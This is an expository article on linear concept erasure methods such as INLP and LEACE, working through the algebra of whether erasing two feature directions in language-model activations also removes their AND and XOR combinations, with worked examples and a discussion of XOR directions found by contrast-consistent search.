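# Does erasing two feature directions also erase their logical combinations?

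## What does it mean to erase a feature, and what is being asked about combinations?

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal vectors so that a simple classifier can no longer read a chosen property of the input from them. Researchers use these methods to keep a model from relying on gender or race, and to find out how a model behaves without certain information. The methods target the properties that someone lists, but their effect on logical combinations of those properties is less obvious.

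An experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, used short statements about cities and set off a long thread on the LessWrong forum, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Half of the statements start with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of each group contain the word "not". Feature A is 1 when a statement starts with "Alice:" and 0 otherwise, and feature B is 1 when it contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Suppose a language model's internal vectors for these statements are edited until no simple classifier can detect either feature. Can a classifier still pick out the statements in which exactly one of the two features holds? Erasing A and B does not guarantee that it can't, even though the answer depends only on A and B.

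### Activations, probes and cells

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each. Every layer adds vectors to it, some from attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and some from feed-forward blocks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, which has 5,120 coordinates in LLaMA-2-13B. The primer defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input. A and B are yes/no features.

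A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, v·x + b, and compares it with a threshold. The weight vector v is a direction in activation space, and the usual evidence that a model has "a direction for" a feature is a probe that predicts the feature well. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores a probe by how far its loss falls below that of the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. A score of zero means that the probe predicts no better than the base rate.

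The statements fall into four groups, or cells, according to the values of A and B. AND is true in one cell, and XOR (exactly one of A and B is true) is true in two.

| Cell (A, B) | Example | A + B | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Bob: The city of Lima is in Peru. | 0 | no | no | no |
| (1, 0) | Alice: The city of Lyon is in France. | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | Bob: The city of Quito is not in Japan. | 1 | no | yes | yes |
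| (1, 1) | Alice: The city of Nairobi is not in Spain. | 2 | yes | yes | no |

### Why two directions are enough for AND but not for XOR

Suppose the model represents the features additively, so that every activation is a common mean, plus a vector a if A holds, plus a vector b if B holds, plus noise, with a and b pointing in different directions. The four cell means are then the corners of a parallelogram in the plane of a and b. "Bob, no not" is at the bottom left, "Alice, not" is at the top right, and the two mixed cells are at the other corners. A linear probe's decision boundary is a straight line in this plane.

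A single line can separate the top right corner from the other three, so a linear probe can compute AND. In terms of the table, the probe computes A + B and sets its threshold at 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives OR. The two additive directions are therefore enough for a probe to compute AND, and the model doesn't need a separate mechanism for it.

XOR is different, because its "yes" corners face each other across a diagonal. A two-line derivation shows that no line will do. Write s(A, B) for the probe's score at a cell mean. Additivity implies

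s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1).

To read XOR, the probe would need both scores on the right to be above its threshold t and both scores on the left to be below it. The right side would then add up to more than 2t and the left side to less than 2t, which is impossible because the two sides are equal.

A probe can still do respectably. OR agrees with XOR in three cells and fails only at (1, 1), so in balanced data it scores 75% on XOR. A commenter in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* makes the same point: about 75% comes "just by computing the or". Noise does not lift this ceiling as long as it has the same distribution in every cell. To see this, let g be the fraction of a cell that scores above the threshold. In balanced data the accuracy on XOR is

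1/2 + 1/4 [g(1,0) − g(0,0)] + 1/4 [g(0,1) − g(1,1)].

If A and B both raise the score, the first bracket is at most 1 and the second is at most 0, so accuracy is at most 75%. The other sign patterns give the same limit. When the cells differ in size, the probe does best by misclassifying the smallest one, and with little noise its maximum accuracy is 100% minus that cell's share of the data.

On balanced data, a probe that always answers "no" is 75% accurate for AND, because AND is false in three of the four combinations of A and B. For XOR, a constant answer is only 50% accurate, and using A and B as separate directions can raise that to at most 75%. An XOR accuracy well above 75% on balanced data therefore means that an additive model of A and B is incomplete.

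### How an eraser works

Linear erasure is an affine edit of the activations (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) meant to leave no linear probe able to predict a feature. The simplest version removes one direction. Average the activations with A = 1, average those with A = 0, and call the difference of the two means δ. Then subtract from each activation its component along δ:

x′ = x − (δ·x / δ·δ) δ.

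The edit is linear, so it acts on the class means just as it acts on single activations. It sends δ to zero, so the two means coincide afterwards. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) named this Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. In their experiments on gender in word vectors, a single projection matched 35 rounds of an older method and disturbed the neighbourhoods of unrelated words less.

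*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced that older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts from a probe instead of the means. INLP trains a linear probe for A, takes its weight vector v, and projects every activation onto the null space of v, the set of vectors whose dot product with v is zero. It then trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects out that probe's direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the more common class. For a yes/no feature, each round removes one dimension.

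The repetition is necessary because a frozen probe and a refitted probe can behave very differently. A frozen probe keeps the weights it had before the erasure. After one round of INLP the frozen probe is useless by construction, since its weighted sum is now the same for every input. A refitted probe, which someone trains from scratch on the edited activations, can often still recover the label, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, because several directions may each carry part of it. A short calculation makes this concrete. Projecting out v changes the difference of means to

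δ − (v·δ / v·v) v,

which is zero only if v is parallel to δ. A trained probe usually tilts its weights away from δ to avoid noisy coordinates, so one projection leaves some of δ behind for the next probe to find. Claims about what an erasure removed therefore have to rest on refitted probes.

Many rounds also mean much collateral loss. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, erased part-of-speech tags from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, with 18 tags in play. Twenty rounds of INLP took away 360 dimensions, and a classifier still beat the majority guess. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), took away 17 dimensions. It looks for the smallest affine edit that does the job, with size measured as the mean squared distance between old and new activations, and it works in stages:

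1. Whiten. Subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cloud of points now has the same spread in every direction.
2. Project. Find the direction in which the whitened activations covary with the label, and isolate the component along it.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply that component by Σ^(1/2) to bring it back to the original coordinates, and subtract it from the activation.

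As one formula, with P for the orthogonal projection onto the direction found in the second step,

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

(If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) For a single yes/no feature and an invertible Σ, multiplying this out gives a form that is easier to compare with Mean Projection:

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

Both methods move activations along δ, but they calculate the distance differently. Mean Projection uses the component along δ, while LEACE uses Σ⁻¹δ, which discounts variation unrelated to the label.

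Belrose and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-coordinate example, restated here in 0/1 values. N and A are independent fair coin flips, the first coordinate is N, and the second is N + A. An orthogonal projection that erases A must replace the second coordinate with a constant. An oblique projection can use the N in the first coordinate to replace N + A with N + 1/2. Both remove A completely, but the oblique projection moves the points only half as far in mean squared distance. Erasure can also do little damage on real data. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

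Overlap between two feature directions also limits how cleanly one can be erased while the other is preserved. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the relation for unit-length directions A and B whose cosine is ρ. Projecting out B orthogonally shrinks A to a squared length of 1 − ρ². A different linear map can erase B and preserve A exactly, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as the two directions line up.

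INLP and LEACE are a few years old and still in regular use. *C²U in RAG* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from systems that retrieve documents for a language model, runs both as baselines. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) does too, and its own best method applies LEACE as its first step.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

The state that these erasers aim for is linear guardedness. An activation linearly guards A if no predictor of the form v·x + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss function one picks (squared error and the log loss of logistic regression are both convex). Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

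- the activations linearly guard A;
- the mean activation is the same for A = 1 and A = 0;
- every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with A.

The step from equal means to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Fix any linear predictor and consider only the inputs with A = 1. Their average loss is at least the loss at their average score, and since the predictor is linear, the average score is simply the score of the mean activation. The same goes for A = 0. If both groups share the mean μ, both bounds refer to one and the same score, so that

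E[L(v·x + b, A)] ≥ E[L(v·μ + b, A)].

The right side is the loss of a constant guess. No linear predictor can beat the best of those.

For the other direction, take log loss and let p be the share of inputs with A = 1, which is also the best constant guess. At v = 0, the slope of the expected loss with respect to v is E[(p − A)x] = −Cov(x, A). If no linear predictor improves on the constant, this slope must be zero, so the covariance is zero. Since Cov(x, A) = p(1 − p)δ, the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal.

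If we erase A and then B with affine edits, a linear probe can't recover either label afterward. An affine edit with matrix M turns Cov(x, A) into M·Cov(x, A), so once the first edit has made this covariance zero, the second edit leaves it at zero.

Linear guarding is defined in terms of convex loss. Classification accuracy is not a convex loss, so a threshold can still beat chance when the class means are equal. Suppose all inputs with A = 0 have the value 0 on some coordinate, while 90% of those with A = 1 have the value −1 and 10% have the value 9. Both means are 0, so A is linearly guarded, and logistic regression on this coordinate returns a constant. Yet a hand-picked threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks positives above negatives.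 Equal means do not make every linear score uninformative by that measure, although a probe fitted to its optimum with logistic loss has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The best-documented gap in linear erasure is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the erased feature. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, which cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Avitan and colleagues found the same pattern in current language models when they erased sycophancy, gender or safety labels in 39 settings across 13 models. A new two-layer network trained on the erased representations beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 percentage points after LEACE and 13.6 after INLP. Results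 varied considerably, and linear erasure was enough for sycophancy. The averages also come from held-out text, so some of the leak may be due to the eraser fitting its training sample imperfectly rather than to a nonlinear code.

Another gap is that an eraser equalises sample means. As He and colleagues stress, guardedness holds on the fitting data and does not automatically carry over to unseen data, and a probe at chance on the fitting data is no evidence about leakage elsewhere because the construction guarantees that result. The sample can also be small for the number of dimensions. There are 1,500 city statements with "not" and 1,500 without, and 80% are used for training, so a distribution in 5,120 dimensions has to be estimated from 2,400 examples. The problem is worse if the model keeps training. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026)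 warns that a network which goes on learning behind a fixed LEACE projection can move the private information into directions that the projection does not touch. Its remedy is to refit the eraser every five epochs.

The theorem also covers only the labels given to the eraser, and neither a bigger sample nor a stable model changes that. LEACE removes linear information about the labels it receives, as *Hidden not Deleted* puts it, and it does not assume that an unrelated task will be unaffected. Nor does it ensure that any other label will be erased. In 0/1 coding, the label for AND is the product AB, and the label for XOR is A + B − 2AB. Both contain the product, and zero covariance with A and with B still allows any covariance with AB. That covariance depends on the interaction vector, the part of the four cell means that A and B do not explain additively.

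Pont and Garth erase one concept with LEACE, fit a new probe for another, and record how much the second concept's score drops. The same method can test whether XOR remains decodable after both A and B are erased. On the city statements, the test erases the two features, trains a new linear probe for "exactly one holds" on the edited activations, and scores it on statements that neither the eraser nor the probe has seen. This probe's accuracy is the leftover decodability of XOR.

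## What does the algebra say survives when A and B are erased?

Linear erasure of A and B removes their additive effects on the activations. AND and XOR stay readable if the two features also have a joint effect on the activations, and if that effect points in a direction the eraser preserves.

### The interaction vector

Write the mean activation of each cell as

mean(A, B) = m + A u + B v + AB w.

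(From here on, v is the vector that belongs to B and no longer a probe's weights.) The formula assumes nothing about the model, because the four vectors on the right can match any four cell means. Filling in the cells gives m = mean(0,0), u = mean(1,0) − m, v = mean(0,1) − m and

w = mean(1,1) − mean(1,0) − mean(0,1) + mean(0,0).

This w is the interaction vector. Switching A on moves the mean activation by u when B is false and by u + w when B is true, so w is the difference B makes to the effect of A. In the city statements, w is zero if replacing "Bob:" with "Alice:" produces the same shift in mean activation with and without "not". *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) applies the same difference of differences to a model's output. That interaction is also symmetric in the two features, and it is zero when the model has no term that couples them.

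The vector also has a geometric meaning. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, point out that the four means form a parallelogram when the interaction is zero, and that otherwise they can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. Erasing two features removes at most two of those dimensions if the eraser removes no more than it has to, so at least one can remain.

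### The survival condition

An activation x is its cell mean plus noise that averages to zero within each cell. To see what an eraser does to it, regress the product AB on A and B by least squares:

AB = α + βA + γB + R.

The residual R is the part of AND that no weighted sum of A and B can reproduce. It has mean zero and zero covariance with both features. Substituting this into the formula for the cell means gives

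x = (m + αw) + A(u + βw) + B(v + γw) + R w + noise.

Part of the interaction therefore travels with A and part with B. Write u′ = u + βw and v′ = v + γw for the full vectors that go with the two features. The covariances that an eraser has to remove are

Cov(x, A) = Var(A) u′ + Cov(A, B) v′,
Cov(x, B) = Cov(A, B) u′ + Var(B) v′.

Unless A and B are the same feature or exact opposites, these two vectors span the same directions as u′ and v′. By a theorem in *LEACE*, an affine edit linearly guards a label exactly when its matrix sends the label's covariance vector to zero. Let P be the matrix of the whole edit that erases both features. Then Pu′ = Pv′ = 0, and the erased activation is

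Px = constant + R Pw + P(noise).

All four cell means now lie on one line, in the direction of Pw. Since Px has no covariance with A or B, only R contributes to its covariance with AB. For XOR, which is A + B − 2AB, the same reasoning adds a factor of −2:

Cov(Px, AND) = Var(R) Pw,
Cov(Px, XOR) = −2 Var(R) Pw.

A linear probe can beat a constant guess only if this covariance is nonzero. If all four cells occur in the data, Var(R) is positive, so whether the covariance is zero depends only on Pw. For an eraser that removes no more than it must, Pw is zero exactly when w lies in the span of Cov(x, A) and Cov(x, B). This condition is the same for AND and XOR, so either both keep some linear signal or neither does, although one may be far easier to read than the other.

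He et al. prove a condition of the same form for the covariance between the activations and the erased feature within a group of inputs that agree on a second feature. LEACE sets this covariance to zero only if it lies in the erased span. This condition, too, applies even when the two features are statistically independent.

If w = 0, the erased activation is a constant plus noise, and all four cell means are equal. A linear probe can then no longer recover any function of A and B, including an AND that a probe read perfectly from A + B before the erasure.

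A combination can be erased even when w is nonzero. One example has balanced cells in a two-dimensional space, with u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (−2, −2). The cell means are (0, 0) for neither feature, (1, 0) and (0, 1) for one feature, and (−1, −1) for both. Adding the two coordinates gives 0, 1, 1 and −2, so a threshold at 0.5 separates XOR perfectly. In balanced data β and γ are both 1/2, so the erased directions are u′ = (0, −1) and v′ = (−1, 0). These span the whole plane, so erasing them leaves nothing. If a combination disappears when its two features are erased, its interaction vector may therefore have been large but in the same plane as the feature directions.

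The condition uses u′ and v′ because u and v can give the wrong answer. Suppose u = v = −w/2 in balanced data. The cell means are then m when the features agree and m − w/2 when they differ, so they encode only XOR. Here w is a multiple of u, but u′ and v′ are both zero. A and B were never linearly readable, so the eraser removes nothing and XOR is unchanged.

The choice of eraser matters only through its null space, the set of directions it sends to zero. He and colleagues cite a result that erasers with the same null space yield identical predictions from unregularised linear models retrained to their optimum. Three erasers have the same null space: a LEACE edit fitted to A and B as two labels, a LEACE edit for A followed by one for B, and an orthogonal projection along both covariance vectors. They can leave w at different lengths, but a refitted probe rescales its weights to compensate.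 INLP usually removes more directions than it needs to, and the extra directions can contain some or all of w. Failure to read XOR after dozens of INLP rounds is therefore weaker evidence that w was zero or lay among the covariance directions.

### A worked example with balanced features

Let u = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and w = (0, 0, 0.2), with m = 0 and a quarter of the data in each cell. The interaction direction w is perpendicular to the feature directions u and v, and a fifth as long. Without noise, linear probes can recover A, B, AND and XOR perfectly from these activations.

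For balanced, independent features the residual is R = (A − 1/2)(B − 1/2). The eraser removes the directions u′ = (1, 0, 0.1) and v′ = (0, 1, 0.1), and w is not in their span. In the noiseless case LEACE leaves w at full length, because its coefficient R is uncorrelated with A and B. Relative to the overall mean, the cells end up at

(A − 1/2)(B − 1/2) w.

In the third coordinate, this is +0.05 for (1, 1) and (0, 0), and −0.05 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its covariance is 0.0125 with AND and −0.025 with XOR, which matches the formulas because Var(R) is 1/16.

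XOR is still perfectly readable, because a threshold at zero separates the mixed cells from the other two. AND is not. "Alice, not" now sits on top of "Bob, no not", and only the mixed cells are elsewhere. AUROC measures the damage: it is the chance that a random input with AND true gets a higher score than a random input with AND false, where a tie counts as half. An input with AND true beats the mixed cells, which make up two thirds of the negatives, and ties with the remaining third. The AUROC is therefore

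2/3 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 5/6,

or about 0.83, down from 1 before the erasure.

This leftover would not show up in accuracy, because a threshold at zero classifies AND correctly in three cells out of four, and so does a constant "no". It does show up in the log loss, which falls from 0.562 for a constant guess to 0.347 for a probe that assigns AND a probability of one half in the two coinciding cells and zero in the mixed ones.

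If normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate, the AUROC for two cells whose means are d apart along the score is Φ(d / (σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. He and colleagues use the same relation in their analysis. The only linear score unaffected by both u′ and v′ points along (−0.1, −0.1, 1), which is tilted slightly away from w, so the mixed cells are 0.099 from the others instead of 0.1. With σ = 0.01, the argument of Φ is about 7, and the AUROC for XOR is 1 to within a millionth. With σ = 0.1, the argument is about 0.70, and the AUROC is 0.76. For AND, the noise changes only the comparison with the mixed cells, and the AUROC becomes 2/3 · 0.76 + 1/3 · 0.5, or 0.67.

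Noise of 0.1 is small compared with u and v, so a probe can identify A and B almost without error before erasure. A weak XOR signal left after erasure can therefore come from activations in which both A and B were very clear.

### How base rates change the answer

The same vectors can give a different result on different data. For independent features with P(A = 1) = p and P(B = 1) = q, the residual is

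R = (A − p)(B − q).

Suppose each feature is true 10% of the time. After erasure the cells sit at these multiples of Pw:

| Cell (A, B) | Share of data | Position, 50% base rates | Position, 10% base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1% | +0.25 | +0.81 |
| (1, 0) | 9% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 9% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| (0, 0) | 81% | +0.25 | +0.01 |

With the shares from the 10% case, the cell where both features hold is now far from the other three, so AND is easy to read. XOR is now the fragile combination, because the mixed cells have moved close to the large cell where neither feature holds. With the vectors from the worked example, a refitted linear probe has the following AUROC.

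| Base rates | Noise σ | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

This is because erasing A and B removes whatever they predict and leaves the rest, and they predict the two combinations to different degrees. In balanced data, a regression on A and B explains two thirds of the variance of AND and none of the variance of XOR. When both features are rare, XOR is nearly the same as A + B, and the regression explains 78% of its variance. The regression explains only 18% of the variance of AND, because the two features rarely occur together and so predict it poorly.

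*How do features act in an individual prediction* finds that a product term with coefficient c contributes an expected interaction of c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the feature means, so a term with a negative coefficient can produce a positive interaction for some inputs. Likewise, the direction in which a cell moves in the erased activations depends on the base rates as well as on w.

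Correlated features need a more general formula, which follows from the properties of R. Weight the value of R in each cell by the cell's share of the data, s. Because R has mean zero and no covariance with A or B, the four weighted values must have the same size and the signs +, −, −, +, in the order (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0). The difference of differences of R must also equal that of AB, which is 1. Together these requirements give

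R = ± k / s, with k = 1 / (1/s₁₁ + 1/s₁₀ + 1/s₀₁ + 1/s₀₀),

and Var(R) = k. A cell's distance from the overall mean is thus inversely proportional to its frequency, and the rarest cell ends up farthest out.

Suppose A and B are each true half of the time but agree in 80% of inputs, so the four cells have shares of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. After erasure, the cells are at 0.1, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.1 times Pw. XOR is as easy to rank as in the balanced case, since the distance between the two groups is still half of Pw. The noiseless AUROC for AND drops from 5/6 to 2/3, because two thirds of its negatives now coincide with its positives. If one cell is empty, k is zero and the residual vanishes. For example, if no "Alice" statement contains "not", XOR equals A + B, so erasing A and B also erases XOR.

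Subtracting average effects is not enough when features are correlated. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) splits image and text embeddings into an object mean, a context mean and an interaction remainder. If certain objects and contexts tend to occur together, the object mean already includes some of the effect of the object's usual context. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) identifies this mixing as the weakness of the standard decomposition and uses oblique projections to avoid counting the shared part twice. The regression that defines R addresses the same problem here.

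A leftover AUROC should be reported with the cell frequencies. At base rates of 10%, a training set as large as the one for the city statements (2,400) would contain about 24 inputs with both features. The high AND scores in the last rows of the table would then depend on a cell mean that is hard to estimate.

### What the erasure test adds for AND and for XOR

Before erasure, a probe can read AND well from two additive directions alone, so its success is no evidence of an interaction. Erasing both features removes this explanation. If a refitted probe for AND then beats a constant guess in log loss on the data used to fit the eraser, the covariance is nonzero, so w is nonzero and lies at least partly outside the erased directions. On new inputs, this inference must also allow for sampling error in the eraser.

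Before erasure, an XOR score clearly above 75%, the ceiling for additive representations, already implies that w is not zero. If XOR remains decodable after erasure, w must also extend beyond the plane that the eraser removes. In the two-dimensional example, w = (−2, −2) lies entirely within that plane.

The test is also more sensitive to weak interactions. In the balanced example with noise of 0.1, a probe can score 75% on XOR before erasure by computing OR, so that score is not evidence of an interaction. After erasure the best accuracy falls to 69%, but this score is evidence of an interaction, because the probe can no longer compute OR and would score 50% if the representation were additive.

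Erasure is more useful for XOR when base rates are low. If both features are independent and true 10% of the time, OR differs from XOR on only 1% of inputs. An additive representation can therefore support 99% accuracy on XOR, so no realistic score on the original activations would show an interaction. Once A and B are erased, any linear signal for XOR must come from w. The baseline is then the 82% accuracy of a constant "no", or preferably its log loss.

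### Leftovers that only a nonlinear probe finds

The survival condition concerns means. Suppose w = 0, so all four cell means coincide after erasure. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 where A and B agree and 3 where they differ. A linear probe for XOR fitted with logistic loss returns a constant. A nonlinear probe can use the distance from the mean, because inputs with exactly one feature tend to lie farther out. For normal noise in one dimension, the AUROC of this distance is (2/π) arctan 3, or about 0.80.

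This example has no interaction vector, and no direction carries XOR. The information about XOR is entirely in the spread. A network could still use it, because one hidden layer is enough to compute a distance. Linear erasure of A and B does not remove this information, and neither would linear erasure of XOR, because the XOR class means are already equal.

Accuracy can make such a leftover look linear. In the same example, predicting XOR whenever the coordinate exceeds 1.57 is right 62% of the time on balanced data, although the coordinate's AUROC is only 0.5.

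If the noise has the same distribution in every cell and w = 0, the erased activations do not depend on A and B, so no probe can recover a combination. A nonlinear probe also does not help with AND in the balanced worked example, because the cells (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same mean and the same noise. The highest AUROC any classifier can reach there is 5/6. Therefore, when a small neural network does better than a refitted linear probe on held-out data, either the cells differ in more than their means, or their means lie along a line in an order that prevents a single threshold from separating the cells where the combination is true from those where it is false. This ordering can occur for AND at moderately unequal base rates, because the mean of (1, 1) may fall between those of (0, 0) and the mixed cells.

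### More than two features

With three features, the formula for the cell means has a vector for each single feature, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. In general each subset of features has its own vector. The empty subset gives the overall level and the N single features give the additive part, so the number of possible interactions among N features is

2^N − 1 − N.

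The number of interaction vectors is 1 for two features, 4 for three and 1,013 for ten. For thirteen features it is 8,178, which exceeds the 5,120 dimensions of an activation in LLaMA-2-13B, so the vectors could not all be linearly independent. Contributors to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discuss a similar count of multi-way XORs. One of them expects models to represent XORs of pairs, but far fewer than all the multi-way XORs.

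The interaction decomposition of Trager and colleagues covers the general case. It splits any embedding that depends on several factors into one component per subset of factors, and each component averages to zero over any of its own factors. A component's dimension is the embedding dimension times the product of (number of values − 1) over the factors in its subset. For yes/no features this product is 1, so each subset contributes a single vector, as in the count above.

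Word analogies are their example for two factors. With "female" and "royal" as the features, the interaction component of "woman" is

1/4 (woman − man − queen + king).

This is zero exactly when the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen, so that the four words form a parallelogram. It also equals ±w/4, the position of the cells after erasure in the balanced worked example. So for balanced, independent features, erasing the features one by one deletes the first-order components of the decomposition and applies P to the higher-order ones.

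For N independent features with base rates pᵢ, the cell means after erasure are a sum of terms, one for each subset of two or more features. Each term is a vector multiplied by the product of the deviations (Aᵢ − pᵢ) in the subset. For a pair, the vector is the pair's interaction averaged over the other features. With three features, it is w₁₂ + p₃w₁₂₃, where w₁₂ is the interaction of the first two when the third is false and w₁₂₃ is the change in that interaction when the third is true. An interaction that reverses sign when the third feature is true can therefore average to zero.

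A three-way XOR shows how complete the cancellation can be. For balanced, independent features A, B and C, the label "an odd number of them is true" equals

1/2 + 4 (A − 1/2)(B − 1/2)(C − 1/2).

A three-way XOR has no covariance with any single feature or any pair. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for scores of input-feature pairs, showing that faithful pairwise indices are zero for every pair on a three-way XOR. If an experimenter erases three features and then finds no trace of any pairwise AND or XOR, a three-way combination may still remain.

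Base rates also matter for larger sets of features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studies features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many learned features. It keeps random subsets of these features and measures what share of the variance in the model's behaviour comes from interactions above a chosen order. The definition fixes the probability p of keeping each feature, so the size of this "interaction share" is specific to that sampling scheme.

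Trager and colleagues also connect the interaction component w to a model's predictions. In the last layer, the log-odds between two possible next tokens are a linear function of the activation. If the effect of A on these log-odds never depends on B, for any two tokens, then w must be perpendicular to every difference between output vectors. So if w does affect the log-odds, the effect of A depends on B for some pair of tokens. They acknowledge that this result does not extend directly to intermediate layers. They also measured the pairwise interaction component for combinations of attributes and objects in ST5-XL, a sentence encoder, and found it large for pairs with strong contextual meanings.

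Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied the same kind of decomposition inside the 32-layer language model Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gives the start and end months of an event and the start month of a second period of the same length, and the model has to supply the month in which that period ends. The right answer depends jointly on the three given months. The researchers ran every combination of months, split the last token's activation into additive and interaction terms, and replaced the activation with its mean plus a single interaction term.

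The unmodified model had the correct month among its top three guesses in 85.4% of cases. Accuracy rose above this baseline when Arora and colleagues discarded every additive term at one position after layer 17, keeping only the mean and the three-way interaction, so the interaction is not negligible. Their edit is stronger than linear erasure in one respect, because it looks up the months in each prompt and subtracts the matching terms. An interaction therefore survives even if it lies in the same directions as the additive parts.

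However, a clear interaction may have little effect on the model's accuracy. The terms for the second and third months and for the third and first months were also strongly organised by the difference between the two months in each pair, but removing either term barely changed accuracy.

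## What have experiments on language models found?

Language models have interaction vectors even for unrelated features. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe can identify almost perfectly which statements contain exactly one of "Alice" and "not", and it still does well after an edit has made "not" unreadable. These results show that the interaction vector w is not zero, but the edit removed only one of the two features, so they don't settle whether w survives when both are erased.

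### A search for truth that found an XOR

The evidence goes back to contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, and it needs no labelled examples. It turns each question into two texts with opposite answers. For a film review, the text x⁺ calls the review positive and the text x⁻ calls it negative. CCS then trains a linear probe with an output p between 0 and 1 to minimise

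[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to one. The second penalises a probe for giving both texts 0.5.

A probe could satisfy both terms by detecting only whether the answer word is "positive" or "negative". CCS prevents this by normalising the activations of the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately. It subtracts each group's mean and divides by that group's standard deviation. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so no linear probe can recover the answer word.

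Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested whether CCS finds truth or merely whatever is prominent. They appended the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, and took activations from layer 30 of 80 in the language model Chinchilla-70B. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, sorted the texts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, but a substantial number of its probes identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

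A CCS probe can do this by detecting whether two features agree. Let A be 1 when the text says "positive", and let B be 1 when it ends in "Shed". A probe for B alone gives both texts of a pair the same output, so the first term of the loss is 1, its worst value. A probe for "A and B agree" outputs B on x⁺ and 1 − B on x⁻, which makes both terms zero. CCS's final prediction is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is exactly B. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any yes/no feature of the question.

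"A and B agree" is the negation of A XOR B. After the normalisation had removed A, CCS found B through A XOR B.

Sam Marks, who wrote *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, doubted that a linear probe could compute an XOR. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied in a forum discussion that the normalisation removes the linear information about A but leaves the XOR, which the model encodes in a nearly perpendicular direction. Shah's direct evidence was plots that the paper does not include. He did not claim that models represent the XOR of every pair of features.

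The algebra of cell means supports his account. Half of the texts in each group end in "Shed", so subtracting the group means leaves cell means of

(B − 1/2)(v + A w).

The mean difference between the two texts of a pair is then (B − 1/2) w. PCA works on these differences. If w were zero, their means would not depend on the inserted word, and PCA would have had little basis for sorting the texts. Its success is therefore evidence of an interaction vector in Chinchilla. Dividing by standard deviations weakens this evidence a little, because if the two groups have different spreads, the division scales v differently in each, and some of v remains in the difference even when w is zero.

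More normalisation would not easily fix this, because the intended target of CCS has the same form. A text that calls a review positive or negative is correct if that word matches the review's sentiment, so correctness also depends on whether two features agree. As Shah pointed out, it is unclear how to normalise away the unwanted XOR without losing the wanted one.

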